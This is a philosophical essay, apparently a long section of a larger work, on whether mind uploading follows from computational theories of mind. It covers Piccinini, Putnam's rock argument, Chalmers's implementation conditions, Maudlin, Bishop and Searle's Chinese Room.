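McCulloch and Pitts proved far less than some readers thought. The mathematician John von Neumann took their work to show that a suitable neural network could do anything that people can describe exhaustively and unambiguously. Piccinini replies that they did not prove this, and that their neurons were simplified and idealised. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* adds that real spikes form continuous patterns in time, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether neural computation is digital.

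The slogan "the mind is the software of the brain" suggests more than that the brain is a network that computes. A programmable computer has a processor and a memory that holds instructions, each of which causes the processor to perform a particular operation. Read literally, the slogan means that the brain has components like these and that the mind is the stored program. Piccinini accepts the odd consequence that a brain could have a mind while processing nothing, as long as its programs were still there. He compares this to saying that people still have minds when they are unconscious.

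On the literal reading, uploading would be much like copying a file, because the program would be separate from the machinery that runs it. But many systems, including simple calculators and many neural networks, compute without storing a program. If the brain is like them, it has no separate program to copy, and an uploader has to copy the network itself. Only neuroscience can settle which kind of system the brain is. Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that the evidence already rules out Fodor's classical version of the language of thought. Neurocomputational functionalists can accept that conclusion, since they are not committed to stored programs or any other particular design.

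### Vehicles and rules

If computation doesn't require a program, something else must distinguish brains and calculators from stomachs and engines. Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. A mechanism is a set of parts whose functions and organisation give the whole its capacities. The vehicles are the states that the system takes in, transforms and puts out, such as the voltages in a chip.

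In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini uses an older, purely digital version of this definition, in which the vehicles are strings of digits. A digit is a state that belongs to one of a finite number of types. Replacing a digit with another of the same type leaves the computation unchanged, but replacing it with one of a different type changes the computation. The order of the digits also matters. A stomach doesn't compute under this definition, because bites of food don't fall into a finite number of types that it treats differently, and digestion doesn't depend precisely on their order. A true random number generator produces strings of digits but doesn't compute, because it follows no rule from input to output. Piccinini's more recent phrase, "multiply realizable variables", drops the requirement that the vehicles be digits, so the definition no longer assumes that brains work like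 digital computers.

A vehicle is medium independent if the rule applied to it depends only on certain differences between its states, and not on any more specific physical property. The rule "turn the output on if both inputs are on" applies equally well to spikes in a neuron, voltages in a wire or water levels in a tank, provided that each has two states the system responds to differently. The rule "break proteins down into amino acids" can't be followed without proteins, so digestion, like catching mice, is not medium independent, even though both are multiply realisable.

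This encourages people to believe in uploading. If what matters about neural activity is a pattern of differences and a rule for changing them, a scan could in principle record both, and a computer could follow the rule using voltages. The inputs and outputs could also change medium, with converters connecting the computer to a camera or a muscle. An artificial brain would therefore not need neurotransmitters in the way that an artificial stomach would need food.

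A medium must still have enough distinguishable states and change quickly enough, so tanks of water would not work as a brain in practice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also cautions that evidence that different things can play the same role is not evidence that any material could. Cao's example of ATP shows that it is not obvious which differences in a brain the rule depends on. Most importantly, medium independence is a property of computation. To conclude from it that a mind could move to another medium, we must also accept functionalism's claim that the mind is nothing more than the computation.

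### Which premises does the view supply?

Neurocomputational functionalism includes premise A, that the processes that make up the mind are computations. It also includes premise B, that performing these computations suffices for the mind, but only if functionalism covers the whole mind. Some functionalists think it does, because they take every aspect of a mental state to be functional. Others exclude how experiences feel, so they accept B only for the rest of the mind.

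Including a premise in a theory does not give anyone a reason to believe it. Chalmers defends the sufficiency of computation by arguing that mental properties, unlike digestion, depend only on the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. Piccinini objects that a pattern detailed enough to determine a system's behaviour will also capture the causal side of digestion, so it doesn't distinguish minds from digestion. A pattern coarse enough to leave out digestion may also leave out part of the mind. Chalmers could reply to the first point that a computer might copy the whole pattern of digestion without breaking down any food, whereas an exact copy of the pattern of thought would itself think. This is plausible for arithmetic, but for consciousness it needs support from something like the replacement argument, so a computational functionalist still has to defend that argument or find another.

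Neither D nor E follows from the view. It is a theory of what it takes to have a certain kind of mind, so it leaves open whether a scan could recover the computations in one person's brain. Two systems could also have exactly the same computational organisation, as two calculators can, and the theory leaves open whether both could be the same person.

That leaves premise C, that a digital computer can perform the brain's computations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* sets out three conditions that bear on it, the first two of which resemble the computability and tractability on Sandberg's list:

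- In-principle computability: a Turing machine could calculate the relevant activity of the brain.
- Tractable computability: a machine that people could really build could do so with the time and memory available.
- Functional preservation: the simulation would keep whatever functional organisation mental states depend on.

The first condition doesn't follow from the Church–Turing thesis, although people sometimes try to derive it that way. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a systematic mathematical procedure can, which implies nothing about brains. The argument needs the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as we like. The second condition could fail even if the first holds. For instance, if brain function depended on quantum effects, the resources needed to simulate it on an ordinary computer could grow exponentially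 with the number of particles.

The paper presents all three as claims on which computational functionalism itself rests. That is too strong for the neurocomputational version. Someone could believe that minds are neural computations and also that no digital computer could perform them, either in principle or in practice. If they were right, classical uploading would be impossible, but neurocomputational functionalism could still be true. Leaving the kind of computation open makes the theory harder to refute but less useful to anyone who hopes to be uploaded to a digital computer.

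### What would an upload have to copy?

Functional preservation is the hardest condition to assess because people disagree about which functional organisation mental states depend on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* treats this as a question about how much detail a description can omit. For example, a description of a system that sorts a list of names might mention only the sorted result, which covers every method of sorting. A more detailed description specifies the method but still covers both a laptop running a program and a person sorting index cards. A description of the hardware distinguishes the laptop from the person.

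The paper defines the "critical level" as the coarsest description that still includes everything consciousness depends on. Systems that match at that level do not differ in consciousness, even if they differ in finer detail. The paper distinguishes five levels that theories treat as critical. It applies these levels to AI systems, but they have equally direct consequences for uploads.

| Critical level | What consciousness depends on | What an upload would need |
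|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How the system responds to its inputs | The person's dispositions to behave, produced by any inner workings |
| Computational | The algorithms that turn inputs into outputs | The brain's algorithms, on any hardware that can run them |
| Intrinsic causal structure | How the system's physical parts constrain one another | Hardware whose parts interact as the brain's do |
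| Organismic | The work of regulating and maintaining a living body | An artificial organism that has to keep itself going |
| Organism–environment | Continuous interaction between a creature and its surroundings | A body, and a world in which to use it |

If the behavioural level were critical, uploading wouldn't require a brain scan, because a sufficiently good imitation built from letters and films would be enough. Most supporters of classical uploading assume that the computational level is critical. The paper compares two simulations. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, because a hurricane consists of moving air and water, but a simulated calculator really adds. Whether a simulated mind is a real mind depends on which of these it resembles, and the hurricane example alone doesn't settle that.

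Adding detail to a simulation, even down to every ion channel, would help if the mind depended on a finer-grained algorithm than expected, but not if it depended on the causal structure of the hardware. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. However detailed the program, a conventional computer moves data between memory and processors on a fixed schedule, so its transistors do not constrain one another as neurons do. On such a theory, an upload might need neuromorphic hardware, in which physical units both store and process information and signal directly to each other. At the two remaining levels, even neuromorphic hardware would not be enough without something like a body. According to the paper, a simulated environment would probably not be enough either, because its constraints would only be programmed imitations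 of physical ones.

Neurocomputational functionalism belongs at the computational level, but Piccinini's account of computation makes this placement less clear. He identifies a computing system's states partly by the components they belong to. A Turing machine's states, for example, belong to the device that reads the tape, not to the tape. A conventional computer emulating a brain represents each neuron with entries in memory rather than with a separate physical part. Chalmers would accept those entries as components, but someone who counts only physical parts with their own functions would conclude that the computer performs a different computation, one that describes the brain's. Two people could therefore agree that the mind is a neural computation and still disagree about whether a conventional computer can perform it.

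## If everything computes, does it follow that a mind can be uploaded?

Whether a conventional computer can perform a brain's computation depends on what counts as a physical system performing a computation. The most permissive answer is pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. If rocks, hurricanes and planets all compute, then brains do too, and Premise A, that the brain processes that make up the mind are computations, seems to need almost no further argument. But uploading requires a computer to perform the same computation as a particular brain, and the versions of pancomputationalism disagree about which computations a system performs.

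### Three versions of the claim

The unlimited version of the claim is that every physical system performs every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces the idea to the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, who used the example of a pail of water. The pail contains so much microscopic activity that, with suitable labels, some of it might by chance match a human program for a while. Putnam gave the first rigorous argument for the idea in 1988, and Searle claimed that his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor.

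Both wanted to show that computation is too widespread to explain minds, and neither was recommending the view as a theory of mind. Putnam had turned against the functionalism he helped to found. According to The Brains Blog's *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, almost everyone who writes about the philosophy of computation wants to avoid the unlimited version, because it would make it trivial to call something a computer.

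Limited pancomputationalism is the much weaker claim that every system performs at least one computation, and that the system's objective properties determine which. People usually arrive at this view by identifying computation with causal structure, since everything physical has some causal structure. Chalmers accepts it, and notes in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that every system implements the trivial one-state automaton and that most implement one that cycles between two states.

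The ontic version is a claim about what the universe is. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and the physicist Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a giant cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have finitely many states and update according to the states of their neighbours. Space, time and every physical quantity would then be discrete at some very small scale. This conflicts with the assumptions of most physics, and there is no direct evidence for the proposal, though it is testable in principle. Others think the universe is a quantum computer, which may just restate quantum mechanics in new terms.

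Some supporters add that computing is all there is to being physical, an idea the physicist John Wheeler summed up as "it from bit". In *Ontic Pancomputationalism*, Piccinini and Anderson describe one such view, which holds that each physical system performs exactly one fundamental computation and that this computation is its whole nature.

Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, complains that it is unclear what question such theories answer. On one of the two readings he considers, the world *is* a computer and physical facts depend on computational ones. Anything that performed the same computation as a hurricane would then be a hurricane, which Müller finds absurd. He adds that two different physical processes can perform the same computation, which would be impossible if the computation fixed everything physical about them.

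On Müller's other reading, the world can be *described* as a computer, so that some program captures every process perfectly. He objects that many formal descriptions fit any one process, and nothing in the process determines which is right. He thinks "everything computes" is best kept as a useful metaphor.

The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic defends the stronger reading against him in Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller's *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009). She replies that the universe computes in a broad, "natural" sense, in which each process determines its own next state. It is obviously not a computer like a PC, she says, since it contains stars and oceans. This broader sense makes the thesis easier to believe but less useful to an uploader. If computing includes whatever oceans do, a brain could compute without doing anything that a digital computer could also do.

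### What a simulation shows

Even if computers could simulate any physical process, including the brain, it wouldn't follow that the brain is a computer. Piccinini calls this kind of mistaken inference the Church–Turing fallacy, because people often cite the Church–Turing thesis to support the claim that computers can simulate any physical process. The thesis doesn't support that claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "simulate." One digital computer can simulate another by computing the same function, as when a new machine runs software written for an old one. Only computers can be simulated in this sense. In the second sense, a program simulates the orbit of Mars by describing it approximately. It starts with numbers for the planet's position and velocity and solves equations to produce more numbers. The program's success is no evidence that Mars itself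 computes anything.

An uploader would make the same mistake in reverse by inferring premise C from a program that predicts someone's brain activity extremely well. The brain might not carry out that program, just as Mars doesn't carry out the program that predicts its orbit. To find out whether it does, we need to know what it takes for a physical system to carry out, or implement, a computation.

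### A rock that runs a program

On the simplest account of implementation, a system implements a computation as long as someone can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical states follow one another in the matching order. Putnam showed that this condition is easy to meet.

Suppose a rock lies in the sun from 12:00 to 12:04, and its total physical states in the four successive minutes are s1, s2, s3 and s4. Putnam argues that these states all differ, because outside radiation is always changing an ordinary object, so it is never in the same total state twice. For an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, we can define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".

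| Minute beginning | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | B |

The rock has now gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton requires. Nothing about the rock favours this sequence. We could get A, A, B, A instead by defining A as "s1 or s2 or s4" and B as "s3". By cutting the time into finer slices, we could match a much longer run, such as everything a computer does while someone types a letter in WordStar.

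One objection is that "s1 or s3" isn't a real state of the rock. Godfrey-Smith has suggested requiring that physical states grouped together resemble one another. Chalmers doesn't rely on this requirement, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings, and he thinks that whether something has a mind should be an objective matter.

Putnam admits that the rock can't implement an automaton that takes in sights and puts out speech, since it has no eyes or mouth. But he argues that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same ones. What happens inside the system would then make no difference to whether it has a mind, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

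### What Chalmers requires

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states an automaton goes through on one occasion. An automaton also has rules for what it would do from other states and with other inputs. A videotape of someone's life goes through the right sequence too, but it couldn't have responded if events had gone differently. Even the transitions the rock did make were unreliable. It went from s1 to s2 because the sun was shining, and it might have done something else under a cloud.

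Chalmers then shows that requiring reliability is not enough. He proves that a rock, or any other system, implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a "clock" and a "dial". A clock is any part that moves dependably through a series of states, and a dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives the clock a separate series of states, which leaves spare states to represent the parts of the automaton that the actual run never reaches. The proof works because automata without inputs are so simple that they follow one path from any starting point and end in a loop.

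It is harder for a physical system to qualify as implementing a computation that takes inputs, because the system's next state must depend on them. But a system can still qualify too easily if it records every input it has received, since each possible input history then has a distinct physical state. Chalmers imagines one device that outputs zero for every number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first device has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second.

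Chalmers concludes that a mind should not be compared with an automaton whose states have no internal structure. He proposes instead what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, whose overall state is a list of the states of its separate parts. A rule for each part determines its next state from the current states of the parts and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of states and inputs.

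A system with ten on-off parts shows how demanding this is. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, overall states, and the rules specify what must follow each one. A run through four states shows only three of these transitions, so at least 1,021 others must also be right even though they don't occur in the run. Adding a single on-off input doubles the number of required transitions to 2,048.

Suppose, as Chalmers does in a similar calculation, that an arbitrary system is equally likely to go from any state to any other. Without inputs, the chance that all 1,024 transitions come out right is one in 1,024¹⁰²⁴, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Being free to choose the mapping helps very little, because there are only about 3.7 billion mappings (10! ways to assign the ten physical parts to the automaton's ten parts, times 2¹⁰ ways to decide which state of each counts as "on"). Chalmers's own example has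 1,000 parts with ten states each, and a brain has vastly more parts.

Chalmers finds one loophole, for a system in which each part keeps a complete record of what all the parts have done. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers thinks that even an imaginary one shouldn't count, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

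Chalmers holds that a system can implement several computations but that which ones it implements is an objective matter. Müller is therefore wrong to group him with Searle among those who think that computing depends on how we describe things. If Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation are roughly right, the wall in Searle's example doesn't run WordStar, and rocks don't have minds like ours.

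### One device, two computations

The conditions rule out rocks without always leaving a single answer. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, reproduce an example of a simple electronic component:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

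If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the component computes AND. If the meanings are swapped, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The component is perfectly reliable, and both readings cover every input.

By itself this seems harmless, because the two readings describe the same pattern of differences with the names swapped. If a mind depends on that pattern, it can't matter which voltage we call 1, any more than it matters whether we write a message in black on white or white on black.

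Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* gives a more troubling example, a component that distinguishes three ranges of voltage. It puts out more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. The component computes AND if we draw the line between 0 and 1 at 5 volts, and OR if we draw it at 2.5 volts. These readings group the voltages differently, so they do more than swap the names 0 and 1.

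Shagrir also describes a component that computes AND wherever the line is drawn. A chain of four components that alternates this kind with the earlier one computes AND, AND, AND, AND on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that one could build very complex systems this way. If computation is enough for a mind, one machine might have two minds, or two copies of the same mind in different states. One copy might see a red ball while the other sees a blue one.

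Chalmers is willing to accept two minds in one piece of matter. He suggests that a large computer running two AI programs at once might have two. Shagrir thinks the cases still make it less plausible that computation is enough for a mind, partly because the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effect on anything. He doesn't claim that ordinary systems run two minds, and he admits he has no proof that they could. An uploader can probably accept the possibility, since they only need the computer to perform the right computation, even if it performs others too. But it does mean that "the computation the brain performs" may not refer to a single computation.

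In an earlier paper, *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) goes further, arguing that the usual definitions of computation don't distinguish desktop computers from stomachs and washing machines, and that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. He thinks neuroscientists view the brain as a computer because they want to explain tasks that involve representing something, and that what the brain's states represent helps determine which computation it performs. On that view, matching a brain's internal pattern might not be enough to match its computation, because an emulation's states might also have to represent the same things.

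### Does unused machinery matter?

Under Chalmers's conditions, whether a machine runs a program depends partly on what it would have done if its input had been different. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that consciousness can't depend on this. Suppose a machine is conscious for a minute because it runs a certain program, and some of its circuits do nothing during that minute because they are needed only for other inputs. If someone had disabled those circuits beforehand, the machine would have done exactly the same things, but it would no longer have met all the conditions for running the program. So if running the program made it conscious, disabling circuits it wasn't going to use would have removed its experience.

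Maudlin's own example is more elaborate. He reduces the active machinery to a device that plays out one fixed sequence of states, then attaches backup machinery that would take over if anything departed from the sequence. The whole system implements the program when the backup is connected and only replays the sequence when it is disconnected, even though the backup does nothing during the run in either case.

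This threatens premise B. If computation depends partly on how a system would respond to inputs it never receives, and experience depends only on what the system actually does, then the computation could change without changing the experience. Campero and colleagues report an observation by the philosopher Colin Klein that supports Maudlin's intuition. Anaesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have happened. We wouldn't expect a drug to make someone unconscious if it only affected neurons that weren't going to fire anyway.

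Some inactive parts do make a difference. A neuron's silence may affect its neighbours, since they would have behaved differently had it fired. Integrated information theory also holds that inactive elements can contribute to consciousness. But the neuron example doesn't answer Maudlin's argument, because nothing that happens while his machine runs depends on the backup.

Klein responds by defining implementation in terms of dispositions instead. A glass is fragile even when it is packed so well that it wouldn't break if dropped. Similarly, a circuit can have and exercise a disposition to respond to its inputs, whatever is happening elsewhere in the machine. According to Klein, a system performs a computation on a particular run if its changes of state are exercises of the right dispositions. Jamming the backup changes what would have happened with other inputs, but it doesn't alter any disposition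 that the machine exercises on this run. A system can therefore perform a computation on some inputs without being equipped for all of them. The rock still doesn't qualify, because it goes from s1 to s2 as the sun warms it, not through any disposition to make that change.

### Dancing with Pixies

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2021) argues on similar grounds that no computation is enough for consciousness. His argument, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies", begins with a simple machine described by Turing, whose arm moves between three positions, Q1, Q2 and Q3. At each tick of a clock, the arm moves to the next position unless a brake is on.

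The brake is an input, so the machine has many possible histories. Over 300 ticks there are 2³⁰⁰ ways in which the brake could be on or off, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But suppose we know that the brake was on for the first tick and off after that. Then only one history matters, and an ordinary digital counter can match it:

| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
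|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's machine | Q1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q1 | Q2 |

Bishop applies the same method to a robot whose program supposedly makes it conscious. Once we know the robot's inputs over some period, we can map the states of a large enough counter onto the states the robot's program went through. Putnam's construction lets us use a rock in place of the counter. So if going through those states made the robot conscious, the rock was conscious too, and so was every other ordinary object. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that the program couldn't have made the robot conscious.

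He claims only that the rock goes through the same trace as the robot's program, not that it implements the program in Chalmers's sense. The argument therefore has to assume that experience depends on the trace alone. Chalmers would say that it also depends on what the robot would have done with other inputs. Bishop (2002) rejects that reply in *Counterfactuals cannot count*.

The story of Joe can be adapted to support Bishop's side. Suppose engineers know what inputs a conscious system will receive, and disable the transitions it won't use, one at a time. Its behaviour on this occasion stays the same throughout, but it ends up as little more than a replay. If the replay isn't conscious, the system's experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded. Chalmers finds both hard to believe when chips replace neurons.

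The cases differ because Joe's chips preserve all his abilities, while these engineers remove the system's. By the end, the system would keep cheering even if the other team won. It is easier to believe that such a system has lost its beliefs as well as its experiences, so it need not be badly mistaken about itself. But it is still hard to see why losing a few unused responses in the early stages should dim anyone's experience at all.

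Klein's account avoids this awkwardness but doesn't by itself rule out the pixies. A counter goes from 3 to 4 because of its own workings, so it exercises a disposition in a way the rock doesn't. To exclude the counter, a defender of computational functionalism can combine dispositions with Chalmers's requirement of separate parts. When a brain or an emulation runs, each part changes in response to what other parts have just done. Nothing in the counter corresponds to one neuron acting on another. This is a difference in what actually happens during the run, so the defender can deny that the counter is conscious without making experience depend on unused machinery.

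This seems to be the best reply to Bishop, and it has a practical consequence for uploads. Suppose someone records every state of an emulation during an afternoon and later plays the states back in order. No simulated neuron acts on any other during the playback, so on this view the person wouldn't live through the afternoon again.

### What each version would mean for an uploader

If unlimited pancomputationalism and premise B were both true, uploading would be pointless as a way to survive, because any rock would already have your mind and would go on having it after you die. The rock would also have everyone else's mind, and so would your brain. A computer, unlike a rock, could still hold a conversation with your family, but the scan would do nothing to bring your mind into existence or keep it going. Most people will take this as a reason to reject either unlimited pancomputationalism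 or premise B, and neither choice helps the case for uploading.

The limited version provides very little support for uploading. If everything computes, then a brain and a laptop both do, but it doesn't follow that they perform the same computation, beyond trivial ones such as the one-state automaton, which every physical system implements. An uploader has to show two things that the limited version doesn't: that a computer can implement the particular computation that matters, and that implementing it is enough for a mind, even though implementing a computation isn't enough for digestion.

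Chalmers's conditions also raise a difficulty for uploads on ordinary hardware. They require each part of the computation to have its own physical region, but computers often move data around in memory and use pointers to keep track of it. The state of a simulated neuron might be stored in one chip now and in another a moment later. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out such an emulation but allow one that performed the same steps without moving the data.

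Chalmers recognises that the condition may be too strong, and suggests either loosening it or treating the computer as implementing a more complicated automaton that bears a suitable mathematical relation to the original. But he shows that without such a condition, the structure of parts would no longer constrain anything, and systems could again qualify too easily. An uploader therefore needs a condition strict enough to exclude rocks but loose enough to admit programs that move around in memory. One probably exists, since a program that follows its pointers has an orderly causal structure that a rock lacks, but Chalmers doesn't supply it.

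The ontic version gives uploading more support. If Zuse and Fredkin were right, a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle simulate a brain exactly, because the brain would be made of discrete cells that follow simple rules. That would settle the part of premise C that concerns computability in principle. It would not make the simulation practical, because the computer would be made of the same kind of cells and would need a great many of them to represent each one in the brain.

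It would also leave open which computation is a mind. A supporter could answer Müller's point about the hurricane by saying that a computer simulating a hurricane doesn't perform the hurricane's fundamental computation. At the fundamental level, it performs the computation of a warm box of silicon, which is why it doesn't make anyone wet. This is a good answer, but it also applies to a computer that simulates a brain. If the fundamental computation is what makes something a mind, the upload isn't one, because it performs the computer's fundamental computation rather than the brain's.

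The supporter could reply that a mind is a higher-level pattern, which brains and computers can share even though they differ at the fundamental level. Uploading needs this further claim, which is computational functionalism about some level above the fundamental one. Someone who accepts it can argue for uploading without the ontic version, and the ontic version's claim that the universe is made of bits does not support uploading without it.

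### Bennett and the division between software and hardware

One form of pancomputationalism seems to count against uploading. Bennett (2023) proposes "pancomputational enactivism" in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. Enactivism is the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable, and that thinking happens partly through what a creature does in the world. On this view, someone who works out a sum on paper is thinking with the pen and paper. Bennett is writing about the limits of machine intelligence, but his proposal also bears on the idea of a mind as software.

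Bennett starts from AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that favours the simplest programs consistent with its experience. Researchers at first thought AIXI set an upper bound on intelligence, but they later found that this depends on which machine interprets the programs. Bennett writes the general case as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it acts. What happens in the world depends on f₁ and f₂ together, so we can't say how well the software performs apart from its interpreter. He thinks that treating software as an intelligent thing that happens to occupy some hardware is a new version of Descartes's division between mind and body, which he calls "computational dualism".

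Bennett's alternative begins with a set of possible states of the environment. Any set of these states counts as a "declarative program", which is true of the states it contains and false of the rest. An environment with three possible states would have 2³, or eight, such programs. To describe a particular system, he picks out a limited vocabulary of programs, such as those that concern one computer. A task consists of incomplete descriptions in that vocabulary and the correct ways to complete them. In this account, software is a state of some hardware rather than a separate thing, and thinking is a change in the state of the environment.

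Classical uploading doesn't require the mind to be a program that engineers could take out of the brain and install elsewhere. This answers a possible objection to uploading, that a mind can't be such a program if there is no software apart from hardware. Chalmers also thinks that a program has no mind by itself, and that only a physical system that implements it could have one. The engineers don't need to know what an emulation would do on every possible machine. They can choose one machine and adjust the program until the two together work as the brain did.

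The enactivist half of the proposal is a more serious obstacle. If thinking extends into the body and the surroundings, then a copy of the brain's organisation leaves out part of the mind. This objection is compatible with pancomputationalism, since Bennett can still hold that the whole system is computational, but it contradicts neurocomputational functionalism, the view that the nervous system's computations are enough for a mind. Someone with a broader computational theory could accept Bennett's point and still hope to be uploaded, if engineers also supplied a suitable body and surroundings.

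Bennett's framework doesn't settle whether that would work. Each task is defined relative to a vocabulary, and the natural vocabularies for a brain and a computer describe different states. To say that a person and their upload are doing the same thing, we would need a rule for matching statements about one with statements about the other. A rule that allowed any matching would make the claim trivial, as Putnam's rock example shows.

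## Which objections to uploading reject the computational theories?

Objections from outside the computational theories deny premise A, that the brain processes that make up the mind are computations, or premise B, that performing those computations is enough for a mind. Using Bennett's enactivism against uploading is an objection of this kind, because it requires first rejecting neurocomputational functionalism. Objections from within accept both premises but deny that a digital computer could perform the computations, that a scan could recover them, or that the person would survive. An objection from outside is only as strong as the reasons for rejecting the theory, and some well-known objections of this kind offer few.

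### Levels and degrees

Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to the idea that a digital AI system could be conscious, according to which level of the system each objection concerns and how much it would rule out if it were correct. A conscious upload would also be a digital system, so most of these objections are relevant to uploading.

The levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr. Level 1 is the system's output for each input, level 2 is the algorithm that produces the output, and level 3 is the physical structure that carries out the algorithm.

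The degrees rank objections by how strongly they count against conscious digital systems. According to a degree 1 objection, consciousness depends on something other than computational structure, or on something in addition to it, but this does not directly rule out a conscious digital system. If a degree 2 objection is right, giving a digital system the right structure would be very difficult, and if a degree 3 objection is right, it would be impossible.

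| Level | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs and outputs | | The computation is too complex to run in practice | Gödel's theorem shows that minds exceed programs; minds depend on chaotic interaction with the world |
| 2. Algorithm | Architecture matters; physical time matters | Representations need someone or something to use them | Processing must be analog |
| 3. Physical structure | Unused machinery can't matter; life is fundamental; quantum effects matter | Brains are too complex and integrated | Integrated information theory; electromagnetic fields; the slicing problem |

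John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's work that human thought must go beyond any program, because people can see that certain formal systems are consistent even though those systems cannot prove their own consistency. In the slicing problem, someone divides a computer in two by inserting an insulator along the length of every wire. Both halves go on running the same program, so computational functionalism seems to imply that one experience has become two.

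Campero and colleagues distinguish the claim that computational functionalism is false from the claim that no digital system could be conscious, which people often treat as the same claim. A computational functionalist can deny that digital systems could be conscious, for instance because they think the brain's computations are essentially analog. Someone can also reject computational functionalism but accept that digital systems could be conscious, if they think consciousness depends on a non-computational feature of hardware that digital hardware could have.

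Most level 2 objections are compatible with the computational theories, because a functionalist can answer them with a richer idea of computation. For example, suppose someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later. If the delay seems to matter, a functionalist can count timing as part of the computation. Most level 3 objections reject the computational theories. Level 1 includes both kinds of objection. Penrose denies that the mind is a computation, but someone who thinks a digital computer would take too long to run the brain's computations can accept A and B and deny only C.

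An objection from outside the computational theories can also succeed without ruling out uploading. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a tiny visual system whose five neurons all fire in response to green light. They recorded each neuron's voltage, then replayed the recording through a device that injects current only when a neuron departs from it. When they showed the system green light again, the neurons behaved as before, so the device injected no current. But the system could no longer respond differently to red light, because the device would have forced the neurons back to the recording. By the usual definitions, adding the device changed the computation, even though the neurons' activity under green light stayed the same.

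Gidon and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation. Even if they are right, an emulation might still be conscious because of its activity. A functionalist can also use Klein's account of implementation to deny that the computation changed on that run, because the neurons were still driving one another while the device was idle.

### Simulated water

The most familiar objection that rejects the computational theories is that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Searle used digestion as his example in 1990. Carboncopies, a group that promotes whole brain emulation, lists later versions that use tornadoes, fire and photosynthesis.

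Chalmers replies that a simulated computer is a computer. He thinks consciousness, unlike wetness or digestion, depends only on a system's pattern of causes and effects, which a simulation can share.

Taken alone, both comparisons beg the question. Comparing the brain to water assumes that consciousness depends on material, and comparing the brain to a computer assumes that consciousness depends on organisation. Each side therefore needs a further argument, which for Chalmers is the replacement argument and for Searle is the Chinese Room.

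Searle imagines himself in a room, following written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. The answers would convince a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, set out his argument in four steps:

1. Computer programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they only specify how to manipulate symbols.
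2. Syntax is not enough for semantics, or meaning.
3. Understanding involves semantics.
4. So a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about conscious understanding, so it is also an objection to uploading. In principle, someone could follow an emulation's rules by hand and understand as little as Searle would in the room.

Chalmers objects that Searle confuses a program, an abstract specification, with the physical process that carries it out. Loginov and colleagues think this doesn't address Searle's argument, because the man in the Chinese room does carry out the program. A better reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

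Loginov and colleagues test this with an imagined native Chinese speaker whose neurotransmitters stop working, so a demon carries the signals between neurons instead. The speaker would presumably still understand Chinese, whether or not the demon did. This suggests that we can't tell whether a system understands by asking the worker who runs it. They suggest that Searle could reply that the speaker, unlike the man in the room, still perceives and acts in the world. That difference matters for a program that only exchanges messages, but an emulation with a camera and a body would be more like the speaker.

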